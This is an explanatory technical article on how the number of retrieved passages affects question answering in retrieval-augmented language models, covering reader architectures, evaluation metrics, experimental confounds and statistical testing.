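# How the number of retrieved passages affects question answering by language models

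## How a language model uses retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of text and gives the results to a language model, which then answers the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name. Without the search, a model has only what it learned in training, which its developers cannot easily correct or extend. An operator can update the text collection more easily, by swapping in new documents without changing the model.

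Every RAG system has a setting for how many passages the model receives with each question, and published systems have used from five to a hundred. The effect of adding passages depends partly on which of five main methods the model uses to combine them.

### From question to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the question "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?" to compare two methods of searching the English Wikipedia of December 2018. Before receiving any questions, the system splits the articles into passages. A **passage** is a short piece of text, often about 100 words, that a search returns as one unit. Wikipedia yields 21,015,324 passages, each with its article's title in front.

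The **retriever** ranks these passages by their likely relevance to the question. BM25, an older retriever, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Its top result here comes from the article on British Cycling, which mentions England and Ireland several times but contains nothing about water. The dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built turns the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then ranks passages by the dot product of each passage's vector with the question's. Its top result comes from the article on the Irish Sea, presumably because "body of water" is close to "sea" and "channel" in the vector space.

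The Irish Sea passage is a **gold passage** because it contains the evidence needed for the answer. The cycling passage is a **hard negative** because it ranks high and looks relevant but does not contain the answer.

The system then passes the top-ranked passages to the **reader**, the model that receives the question and the passages and produces the answer. The **passage count**, k, is the number of passages the reader receives for one question. When k = 0, the reader gives a **closed-book answer**, using only what it learned in training.

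Two scores recur throughout the research. **Answer recall at k** measures the retriever by the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the correct answer. With k = 1, the question about the Irish Sea counts as a success for the dense retriever and a failure for BM25. **Exact match** (EM) measures the whole system by the percentage of its answers that are identical to an accepted answer after simple normalisation, which usually means converting text to lower case and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. For example, "The Irish Sea." matches "Irish Sea", but "the sea between them" does not.

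Developers often train a reader on questions paired with passages. The **training count** is the number of passages per question during training, and the **test count** is the number the reader receives per question in use or evaluation. A set-up has a **matched count** when the two are equal. Izacard and Grave (2020) used 100 passages for both in the main experiments of *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their reader with 24 passages per question, one of which contained the answer, and later gave it as many as 100. Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10 passages, then chose the test count using a separate set of questions. A general-purpose model that only receives passages in its prompt may have no single training count.

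Three test sets supply most of the questions:

- **Natural Questions**, from Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, consists of real queries to Google, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages.
- **TriviaQA**, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents for each question.
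- **HotpotQA**, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs.

One HotpotQA question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph about an album by Malfunkshun identifies Wood as that band's singer. Only the second of these two gold passages contains the answer, so the question is a good test of whether a model can combine passages.

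### Extracting a span from each passage

Karpukhin and colleagues' reader can only copy a span, meaning a run of consecutive words, out of a passage. It processes each of the k passages separately, together with the question, using BERT, a network that computes a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). From these vectors it calculates two probabilities for each token in passage i: that the answer starts there and that the answer ends there. The score of the span from token s to token t is the product

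$$P_{\text{start},i}(s)\times P_{\text{end},i}(t).$$

The reader also gives each passage a selection score. The final answer is the best span from the passage with the highest selection score.

The second score is necessary because the start probabilities add up to one within each passage. The best span in the cycling passage, perhaps "Isle of Man", can therefore score as high in its own passage as "Irish Sea" does in the other. The selection probabilities add up to one across all k passages, so each added passage competes with the rest, and a single hard negative with too high a selection score can make the reader return a wrong answer. The original reader does not use the retriever's scores at this stage; Ma (2022) later experimented with combining the two.

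The amount of computation grows in proportion to k, since the model runs once for each passage. The waiting time can grow more slowly. Karpukhin and colleagues fitted 100 passages into one batch on a single graphics processor and measured about 20 milliseconds, almost the same as for one passage.

This reader compares passages only through their numerical scores, so the text of one passage cannot change how the model interprets another. On the HotpotQA question, it might still pick "Malfunkshun" because that paragraph mentions that Wood later joined Mother Love Bone, but it cannot connect this to the fact about "Apple" in the other passage.

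### Summing probabilities over passages

Lewis and colleagues replaced copying with generation: their reader writes the answer token by token. It too works from one passage at a time, but it then adds up the probabilities that the different passages give to the same answer. Each passage z has a weight p(z|x), which comes from the retriever's score for that passage given the question x. The paper has two versions. In RAG-Sequence, one passage at a time accounts for the whole answer y:

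$$p(y|x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z|x)\prod_{i}p(y_i\,|\,x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In RAG-Token, the sum moves inside the product, so each token $y_i$ can come from a different passage:

$$p(y|x)\approx\prod_{i}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z|x)\,p(y_i\,|\,x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The difference can change the answer. Suppose the retriever returns two passages for the question about the body of water, one on the Irish Sea and one on the North Channel, the strait between Scotland and Northern Ireland. The following probabilities are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

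| | Irish Sea passage (weight 0.6) | North Channel passage (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First word: "Irish" / "North" | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| After "Irish": "Sea" / "Channel" | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| After "North": "Sea" / "Channel" | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

RAG-Sequence multiplies along each passage first and then adds:

- "Irish Sea": 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.490
- "North Channel": 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.378

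RAG-Token adds at each word and then multiplies:

- "Irish Sea": (0.54 + 0.04) × (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.336
- "North Channel": (0.06 + 0.36) × (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.378

The most probable answer is now wrong. After the word "Irish", the North Channel passage still has its full weight of 0.4, although "Irish" was unlikely given that passage, and this makes "Channel" more likely as the second word. The probability of "Irish Channel", a name neither passage supports, rises from 0.090 under RAG-Sequence to 0.244 under RAG-Token.

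Using different passages for different parts of an answer is useful when the answer needs material from several places. For example, when Lewis and colleagues' RAG-Token model was asked to write a quiz clue for "Hemingway", it drew on one document for the title "A Farewell to Arms" and another for "The Sun Also Rises".

In both versions, the retriever's ranking affects the answer. Under RAG-Sequence, a passage with a weight of 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to the probability of any answer, however misleading the passage is. Several passages of modest weight can together outweigh the top passage if they support the same answer.

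For RAG-Token, the amount of computation grows in proportion to k, because each new token requires one prediction per passage. RAG-Sequence runs a separate search for good answers with each passage, then scores each candidate with every passage whose own search did not produce it. If each passage contributes b candidates, this can take up to k × kb scorings, which grows with the square of k. A shortcut in the paper skips the extra scoring by treating the missing probabilities as zero.

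Like the extractive reader, the model cannot compare the text of one passage with the text of another. RAG-Token has a narrow exception, because when the model predicts the next word from one passage, its input includes the words already written, which may come from a different passage.

### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave's reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, combines information from the passages as it generates the answer. In this encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns input text into vectors, and the decoder generates the output from them. The encoder processes each passage separately, along with its title and the question. The system then joins the k sets of vectors end to end, and the decoder draws on all of them at every step.

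Encoding the passages separately saves work because of how attention operates. Attention lets a model use information from other tokens when it computes the vector for one token. In its standard form it compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Izacard and Grave cut each passage to at most 250 tokens. A hundred passages of that length, joined into one text, would make 25,000 tokens and 625 million pairs. Encoded separately, they make 100 × 250², or 6.25 million pairs. The encoder's work therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages, and so does the decoder's work on the passages for each token of the answer. *REFRAG* (2025) points out that the decoder still has to process the vectors for every token of every passage.

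On the HotpotQA question, the decoder can take the link between "Apple" and Andrew Wood from one passage and the name of his earlier band from the other, but it cannot re-encode the Malfunkshun passage in light of the Mother Love Bone one. The retriever's scores determine which passages enter and are not used after that, so the decoder has to determine which passages to give weight to.

### Cross-attention to retrieved chunks

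In Fusion-in-Decoder, the decoder uses cross-attention, which is attention from one text to another, to read the encoded passages. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduces RETRO, a general language model that also uses cross-attention and repeats the search as the text goes on. RETRO divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it retrieves k similar pieces from a database. Each piece is 128 tokens long and consists of a matching chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A small encoder processes each piece separately, with some input from the chunk used for the search. In every third layer, starting from the sixth, the main model attends to all k encoded pieces at once while it predicts the next stretch of text.

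RETRO's computation grows in proportion to the amount of text retrieved. It can compare the retrieved pieces only in the main model's cross-attention layers, much as in Fusion-in-Decoder. Unlike Fusion-in-Decoder, RETRO counts k per chunk, so a text of 2,048 tokens, or 32 chunks, can involve up to 32 sets of k pieces. A value of k in a RETRO experiment is therefore not equivalent to the same k in a system that searches once per question.

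A newer design, described in *Retrieval from Within* (Hoffer, Blau and colleagues, 2026), encodes every chunk of the collection in advance and stores the vectors, so no chunks have to be encoded at question time. The decoder attends to the stored vectors of the k chunks it needs. For a question of $L_q$ tokens and chunks of $L_c$ tokens, they estimate that the computation before the first word of the answer is on the order of $L_q(L_q+kL_c)$, which again grows linearly with k.

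### Placing all passages in the prompt

The simplest and most usual practice today is to paste the k passages and the question into one prompt, which *RAGSmith* (2025) calls "prompt stuffing". This needs no special architecture and works with decoder-only models, which treat the prompt and the answer as one continuous text. *UNREAL* (2026) notes that decoder-only models are more widely adopted than encoder-decoder models.

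*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical prompt layout. The prompt begins with an instruction to answer using only the search results and a warning that some of them might be irrelevant. The passages follow, each with a number and its title. After the passages come the question and the word "Answer:", and the model continues from there.

Because the whole prompt is one text, standard attention makes the work before the first word of the answer grow as $(L_q+kL_c)^2$. For small k the effect is hard to notice, since fixed costs and other parts of the model take up most of the time. Hoffer and colleagues measured the time to the first token on one H100 graphics processor, with chunks of 128 tokens:

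| Passages (k) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the passages anew for each question (ms) | 60.9 | 69.3 | 103.3 | 226.9 | 518.5 |
| Cross-attention to stored vectors (ms) | 33.8 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 45.5 |

Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 10 adds about 8 milliseconds, while increasing it from 50 to 100 more than doubles the time. The first method took 7.81 seconds with 500 passages.

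How much this matters depends on the length of the answer and on the hardware. *MemLLM* (2026), which concerns models running on users' own devices, reports that processing the prompt takes up most of the response time, because the passages run to thousands of tokens and the answers are short. But with 20 passages and a fast processor, Hoffer and colleagues' standard system wrote about 28 tokens a second, so a 128-token answer took roughly 4.5 seconds, while processing the prompt took a tenth of a second. For an answer as short as "Irish Sea", processing the prompt would again take most of the time.

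The extra computation lets the model compare passages directly. *SIFT* (2026) describes how the passages attend to one another, so the model can use the paragraph on Mother Love Bone to interpret the one on Malfunkshun before it starts writing. In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to what precedes it, so the model can interpret each passage using only the ones before it. If the question comes at the end, the model also processes every passage before it reaches the question, which is why Liu and colleagues tested prompts that state the question both before and after the passages.

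Some systems save time by giving up some of the attention between passages. They compute the model's internal vectors for each passage once, then store them for reuse. With full reuse, the model doesn't process the passages again at the prompt stage, so it computes no attention between them. This makes the system similar to Fusion-in-Decoder in how it can compare passages. *SIFT* restores some of the lost attention by recomputing only the parts where attention is strongest. Two systems that both put 20 passages in a prompt can therefore differ in whether those passages affect one another.

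## How to measure the effect of the passage count

Published systems differ in their retrievers, readers and prompts as well as in k, so comparing one system at 5 passages with another at 100 reveals little about the effect of k. A useful experiment varies only k within a single system.

### Running the experiment

The collection, the passage length and the retriever have to stay fixed while k, the number of retrieved passages, varies. Passage length matters because the same k returns more text when the passages are longer. *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini* (2019), an early study that plotted recall and exact match against k, compared searches that returned 5 articles, 29 paragraphs or 78 sentences.

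Splitting the text can also make answers unrecoverable before the search begins. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut Wikipedia paragraphs into 80-token pieces and discarded the very short leftovers. This left 23 of the 500 test questions without a recoverable answer, compared with 3 when the pieces were 140 tokens long. Such losses limit the highest answer recall possible at every k.

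Changing the retriever can turn right answers wrong on some questions, even when the number of passages, k, stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced BM25 with the dense retriever BGE on HotpotQA at k = 10. BGE missed the relevant passages for 143 questions that BM25 had covered, and the reader's answer went from right to wrong on 24 of these. Researchers who changed the retriever and k together could not tell which change caused such losses.

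The next step is to search once per question, save the best 100 passages in order, and take every smaller set from the top of that list. The sets are then nested, so the 20-passage prompt contains all the passages of the 10-passage prompt and ten more. If the system uses a reranker (a second model that re-sorts the results), it should sort the full list before the experimenter cuts it, since reranking each set separately puts the shared passages in a different order in each set. Before generating any answers, Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, ran every search twice and confirmed that both runs returned the same documents in the same order with identical text.

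A practical series of counts is 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each step from 1 onwards roughly doubles the count because later passages add less. In the BERTserini experiment, recall was still rising at k = 100, but more slowly than at smaller k. The run at k = 0 is needed to tell whether retrieval helps at all. It needs a slightly different prompt, since there are no passages to mention. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used the same instruction with and without passages, and added only the documents and a sentence about them when k was above zero.

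The prompt's wording should otherwise stay constant and suit the system's purpose. Muthyam's prompt instructed the model to use only the passages and to reply "NOT_FOUND" if they lacked the answer. Ning's prompt also allowed the model to use its own knowledge. The stricter prompt puts small passage counts at a disadvantage, because small sets lack the answer more often and the model isn't allowed to use what it learned in training.

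For each question at each k, the experimenter saves the answer, its score, whether the correct answer occurs in the passages, and how many passages and tokens the reader received. The analyses below require these individual records, which nobody can reconstruct from published averages.

### Separating recall from use

Accuracy at a given k is the sum of two parts, one for questions whose answer is among the passages and one for the rest:

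$$\text{accuracy}(k)=R\cdot u+(1-R)\cdot g$$

Here R is answer recall at k, u is accuracy when the answer is among the passages, and g is accuracy when it is not and the reader must rely on its training or guess. All three can change with k. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) defines a stricter version of u, which covers only questions whose complete gold evidence is in the top k. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) multiplies the probability of successful retrieval by the probability of a correct answer given that success, which leaves out g. This hardly matters for a reader that can only copy from passages, but it underestimates the accuracy of one that can answer many of the questions from its training.

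The following figures are invented:

| k | R | u | g | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.12 | 47.0% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.82 × 0.58 + 0.18 × 0.11 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.52 + 0.10 × 0.10 | 47.8% |

Recall rises throughout, but accuracy peaks at k = 20. To split the change between two counts, multiply the change in each quantity by the average of the others (written with a bar):

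$$\Delta\text{accuracy}=\Delta R\,(\bar u-\bar g)+\bar R\,\Delta u+(1-\bar R)\,\Delta g$$

When the number of passages rises from 5 to 20, better recall raises accuracy by 0.12 × (0.60 − 0.115), or 5.8 percentage points. Poorer use of the passages lowers it by 3.3 points, nearly all of it from the change in u, so the net gain is 2.5 points. From 20 to 100 passages, better recall raises accuracy by only 3.6 points and poorer use lowers it by 5.3, so accuracy falls by 1.7 points.

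A fall in u can occur without poorer use of the passages, because u covers a different group of questions at each k. At k = 20 it includes the 12% of questions whose answer first appeared between ranks 6 and 20, and these may be harder. If the reader still answers 62% of the original group correctly but only 35% of the added questions, u falls from 0.62 to 0.58 even though the reader does no worse on the original group. Because the top 20 passages include the top 5, the reader's accuracy at k = 5 and k = 20 can be compared on only the questions whose answer was already in the top 5. A fall in accuracy on these questions does indicate poorer use.

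The same ambiguity affects published results. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *UnitedQA*, tested an extractive reader on Natural Questions with 20 and then 100 passages. Recall rose from 78.4% to 85.4%, and exact match from 49.8% to 51.8%. An extractive reader has a g close to zero, so dividing exact match by recall gives u, which fell from about 0.64 to 0.61. By the formula above, recall added 4.3 points and poorer use removed 2.3. Cheng and colleagues thought noise from the extra passages was the likely cause. But the totals would be the same if the reader had kept its accuracy on the questions already covered and answered 29% of the newly covered ones correctly.

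### Following individual questions

An average can stay flat while many answers change. In this invented example, 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| Question | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy is 50% at every count above zero, but four of the six results change between 5 and 100 passages. With 100 passages, the system answers C and D correctly, which it missed with 5, but it now misses B and E. An operator who saw only the averages would conclude that the extra 95 passages made no difference.

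Cao and colleagues defined two measures that work on individual questions. Let f(q, k) be the score on question q with k passages, Q the set of questions, and K the set of counts above zero, in increasing order k₁, k₂ and so on. The **no-degradation rate** (NDR) is the share of results with passages that are at least as good as the closed-book result for the same question:

$$\text{NDR}=\frac{1}{|Q|\,|K|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k)\ge f(q,0)\right]$$

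The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The table has 18 results with passages. Only two of them, D at k = 5 and k = 20, are worse than closed-book, so the no-degradation rate is 16/18, or 89%.

**Retrieval size robustness** (RSR) is the share of results that are at least as good as those at every smaller count above zero:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{1}{|Q|\,(|K|-1)}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{i>1}\mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k_i)\ge f(q,k_j)\text{ for all }j<i\right]$$

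Results at the smallest count are left out because there is no smaller count to compare them with, which leaves 12 results. B fails at k = 100. E was right at k = 5 but wrong at k = 20 and k = 100, so it fails at both. With three failures, the score is 9/12, or 75%. Cao and colleagues also averaged both measures over three passage orders and two retrievers.

The model answers question F wrongly at every passage count, so F never gets worse and passes all of these tests. A model that answered every question wrongly would score 100% on both measures. Cao and colleagues therefore also reported a combined score, which multiplies average task performance by a robustness average. The no-degradation rate can also mislead when comparing models, because with right-or-wrong scoring, only questions that a model answers correctly without passages can degrade. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 20%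 has a no-degradation rate of at least 80%, however badly it uses the passages. Reporting losses as a share of the results for questions that were right at k = 0 is more informative. In the table, those questions are A and D, which have 2 losses in 6 results, or 33%.

Retrieval size robustness also depends on which series of passage counts is tested. Each new count has to match the best earlier result, so a longer series gives a question more chances to fail, and scores from studies with different series are not comparable. Cao and colleagues offer a less strict version that counts the pairs of sizes where performance rises and the pairs where it falls. As printed, its formula gives 0.5 to a question that is answered correctly at every size, because ties count as zero, so users must decide how to treat ties.

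Some changes in these tables will be random, because language models can answer the same prompt differently. Ning measured this on 400 Natural Questions, keeping k at eight documents while enlarging the search collection. Exact match changed by only 1.5 points, but on 40 questions the system gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. Two answers to the identical prompt disagreed in meaning 10.9% of the time, and two answers from different collections disagreed 21.1% of the time, so only the remaining 10.25 points are attributable to the collection.

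Experimenters can make the same correction for passage counts if they run each k at least twice. Cao and colleagues ran each set-up once. They used settings meant to remove randomness, but noted that these do not make the proprietary models' outputs fully repeatable, so some of the degradation they measured may be due to chance.

### Faults that look like effects of k

**Truncation.** A reader may receive less text than the nominal count implies. Muthyam gave a small model, FLAN-T5-base, between 2 and 5 passages, and the software cut off inputs at 512 tokens. These are the averages over eight configurations:

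| k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the assembled passages | 69.9% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Exact match | 45.5% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 242 | 341 | 425 | 470 |

Exact match drops by 11 points from k = 3 to k = 5, although the answer is present more often. Muthyam favours the explanation that too much context overloads the model, but mentions truncation as another possibility. Truncation deserves more weight, because the inputs averaged 470 tokens, so close to the limit that many had probably reached it. The question came after the passages, so a cut at the end would remove the question first, and the model would then fail however good the passages were.

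When the input was too long, Cao and colleagues dropped the lowest-ranked documents until the rest fit, so a run labelled as 100 documents could contain fewer. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes a cap for two systems that keeps the first 100,000 tokens of evidence and doesn't mark where the text was cut. Its main experiments had no such cap, and it compared the text saved from the reader's input with the text the retriever had assembled. The two were identical in all seven conditions. This check takes little effort and shows whether the reader received the k passages reported on the graph.

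**Order.** Re-sorting passages can change results even when none are added. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested a program that estimates whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. The experimenters re-sorted the original passages with BM25 before adding any, and they warn that this alone can shift the scores. A passage-count experiment should therefore use one ordering rule throughout. Even then, adding passages changes how far the old ones are from the question or the start of the prompt. Separating this effect from that of the new passages' content requires the controls described later, with the causes of a fall in performance.

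**Answer length.** Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in a full sentence. If the reader writes longer answers when it has more passages, its score can fall even though its answers remain correct. Token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, has a milder form of the same problem. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. On a set of questions about long conversations, changing only the answering prompt raised one model's F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%.

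Exact match also rejects some acceptable short answers. Cheng and colleagues inspected 30 answers that their extractive and generative readers both produced but that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Around 30% were valid, such as "65" where the accepted answer was "65 years".

The alternatives also have faults. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) treats containment, which checks whether the response contains the accepted answer, as an upper bound on what string matching can credit. A response can pass this check by listing several candidates without committing to any of them. The same paper found that a language model judge was lenient, with many false positives. Cao and colleagues checked for containment first, then had three models judge the remaining cases and took the majority verdict. Pairs of these judges agreed 91.8% of the time, but they could still have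 made the same errors. Reporting exact match, containment and average answer length at each k would reveal most of these problems.

**Chance matches.** Answer recall counts any passage that contains the answer string, even if the passage has nothing to do with the question. Muthyam gives "South", "5,000" and "VH1" as answers likely to turn up in unrelated text. The risk grows with k. In the invented example, suppose that at k = 100 the string appears only by chance for 5% of all questions, and that the reader answers 10% of those correctly. True recall is then 0.85 instead of 0.90, and u is 0.54 instead of 0.52, so part of the apparent decline in the use of the passages comes from counting chance matches.

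A stricter rule accepts only the passage from which the question was written. *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline* (2020) used this rule alongside string matching, and Muthyam accepted only pieces of the original paragraph. This rule errs in the opposite direction, because it rejects other passages that may also contain good evidence. *Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems* (2024) found that readers given few passages answered correctly from text that nobody had labelled as relevant, and the usual recall figure did not count that text as correctly retrieved. A reasonable compromise is to calculate recall both ways and check by hand a sample of the questions on which the two results differ.

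Questions that need several facts require another measure, because the retrieved passages may contain the answer string but not an earlier fact needed to reach it. For HotpotQA, *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (2021) reports "chain recall", which counts a question only if both gold passages are retrieved. Even with 200 passages, a pilot for *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) retrieved 96% of the individual gold facts but the complete set for only 90% of questions.

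### Sampling error and the choice of k

A test set is a sample of the questions that users might ask, and a different sample would give a different score. Suppose the system in the invented example answered 1,000 questions, with 495 correct at k = 20 and 478 at k = 100. The saved results show that the extra passages gained 70 answers and lost 87. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions. With G gains, L losses and n questions, this is

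$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{G+L}{n}-\left(\frac{G-L}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.157-0.0003}{1000}}\approx 0.0125$$

or 1.25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, from −4.2 to +0.8 points. It includes zero, so these results do not establish that 100 passages are worse than 20. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a much wider interval, from −6.1 to +2.7.

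McNemar's test, which *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) applies to paired results of this kind, leads to the same conclusion. Its statistic is (L − G)²/(L + G), which here is 289/157, or 1.84. This is below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.

With the same proportions of gains and losses on the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions, the interval would run from −3.0 to −0.4 and exclude zero. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 points requires about 4,300 questions. More are needed if the questions come in groups, such as several about one paragraph, because results within a group tend to go up or down together. On DROP, a reading test built this way, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

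*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for studies that publish only averages. The standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is about the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is accuracy and n is the number of questions. In the 50-question pilot for *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, GPT-5 scored 78% with 200 retrieved passages and 82% with a prompt that was certain to include the evidence. The difference is 4 points, or two questions, and its standard error under Wang's rule is about 5.9 points.

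Averaging repeated answers to each question helps when much of the noise comes from the model. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a paired comparison can detect differences of about 8 points, or 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers per problem. Averaging cannot make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to reduce noise, unless the system will also be used at that setting, because the change can affect the scores.

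The highest point on a curve is partly due to luck. If eight passage counts are equally good and the standard error of the difference between any two is 1.25 points, as above, the best-looking count will on average score about 1.3 points above the mean of the eight. Muthyam compared 32 configurations on the same 500 questions, and the best exact match, 49.6%, is probably a little higher than that configuration would achieve on new questions. To avoid this, an experimenter can choose k on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Cheng and colleagues selected their training settings on a development set, then trained the chosen configuration three times with different random seeds and reported the median result on the test set.

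## Answering with no passages, and what the first ones change

In two early comparisons on Natural Questions, systems with retrieval scored 8 and 15 points higher in exact match than models that answered closed-book.

| Closed-book model | EM | Model with retrieval | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, with salient-span training | 36.6 | RAG-Sequence | 44.5 |
| Transformer without retrieval, 7 billion parameters | 30.4 | RETRO, 7.5 billion parameters, 20 passages | 45.5 |

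The first pair comes from Lewis and colleagues, and the two systems differ in much more than retrieval. T5 has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while BART, the model that writes RAG's answers, has 400 million. T5 also had salient-span training, which teaches a model to fill in names and dates removed from sentences. Without that training, T5 scored 34.5. RAG started with a retriever already trained to find answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions. The 7.9-point gap is therefore a difference between two complete systems, and isolating the effect of retrieval would require a score for BART trained on the same questions without passages.

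The second pair is a closer match because Borgeaud and colleagues trained both models, which are nearly the same size and differ mainly in retrieval. RETRO had retrieved text throughout its original training, and its 20 passages came from the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues. The 15.1-point difference is therefore a better estimate of what retrieval added to a model of that generation, but it includes the benefit of training the model to use retrieved text.

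### Two kinds of closed-book score

The score of 30.4 belongs to a model that never had retrieval. A reader trained with passages and then given none is a different case, and it matters to anyone whose search service might fail. Borgeaud and colleagues tested this by switching off RETRO's retrieval. These are the results for the largest models:

| Test | Never had retrieval | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
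|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a text (LAMBADA), accuracy | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| Web text (C4), bits per byte | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021, bits per byte | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. By this measure, RETRO with retrieval off did about as well as the model that never had retrieval. One likely reason is that the first chunk of every training text came without retrieved pieces, so RETRO's training always included some prediction without them.

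The same researchers also added retrieval to models that were already trained, a method they call "Retrofitting". They froze the original weights and trained only the new cross-attention layers and the small encoder, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. This took 3% as many text sequences as the original training. When there is no retrieved text, the new layers pass their input on unchanged, so closed-book performance stays exactly the same. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, performance without retrieval got worse.

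All of these tests measure text prediction. A reader fine-tuned on thousands of questions, always with passages, could lose more when the passages are removed. *REDSearcher* (2026) hints at this. It describes a model trained to answer hard questions through many rounds of searching, which scored lowest of the systems compared when it had no search tools. The paper attributes this to less reliance on memorised facts, or to less overlap between the test and the training data. But the systems were built on different models, and this one may have started with less knowledge. Testing the same model before and after its search training would show whether the training lowered its score.

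Someone deciding whether to add retrieval needs the original model's closed-book score, while someone planning for a search failure needs the trained reader's score with no passages.

### Closed-book and retrieval scores since 2023

Larger models have closed the gap on some test sets and not on others. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) collects published results that include GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a much smaller model with retrieval:

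| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, closed-book | 40.3 | 84.8 | 31.3 |
| Llama3-RankRAG, 8 billion parameters, with retrieval | 50.6 | 82.9 | 57.6 |

The scores come from different studies with different scoring rules, so the two-point gap on TriviaQA means little. The 26-point gap on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, is too large for those differences to explain.

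Experiments that test the same model with and without passages are more informative. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions. Of the questions each model had missed without passages, it answered between 16.2% and 20.6% correctly, depending on the model, when given eight passages from a collection of 22 million web documents. Doubling the collection, still with eight passages, added only another 2.8% to 4.4%. Most of the benefit came from having any retrieval, and the gains did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

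*NanoKnow* (2026) is compatible with this, though its results seem at first to contradict it. It tested nanochat, a family of small models with known training data, and gave each model a passage that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 2.4 times the closed-book level for the smallest model and 1.9 times for the largest. A larger model gets more questions right closed-book, so retrieval can fix the same share of its misses and still add less to its total score.

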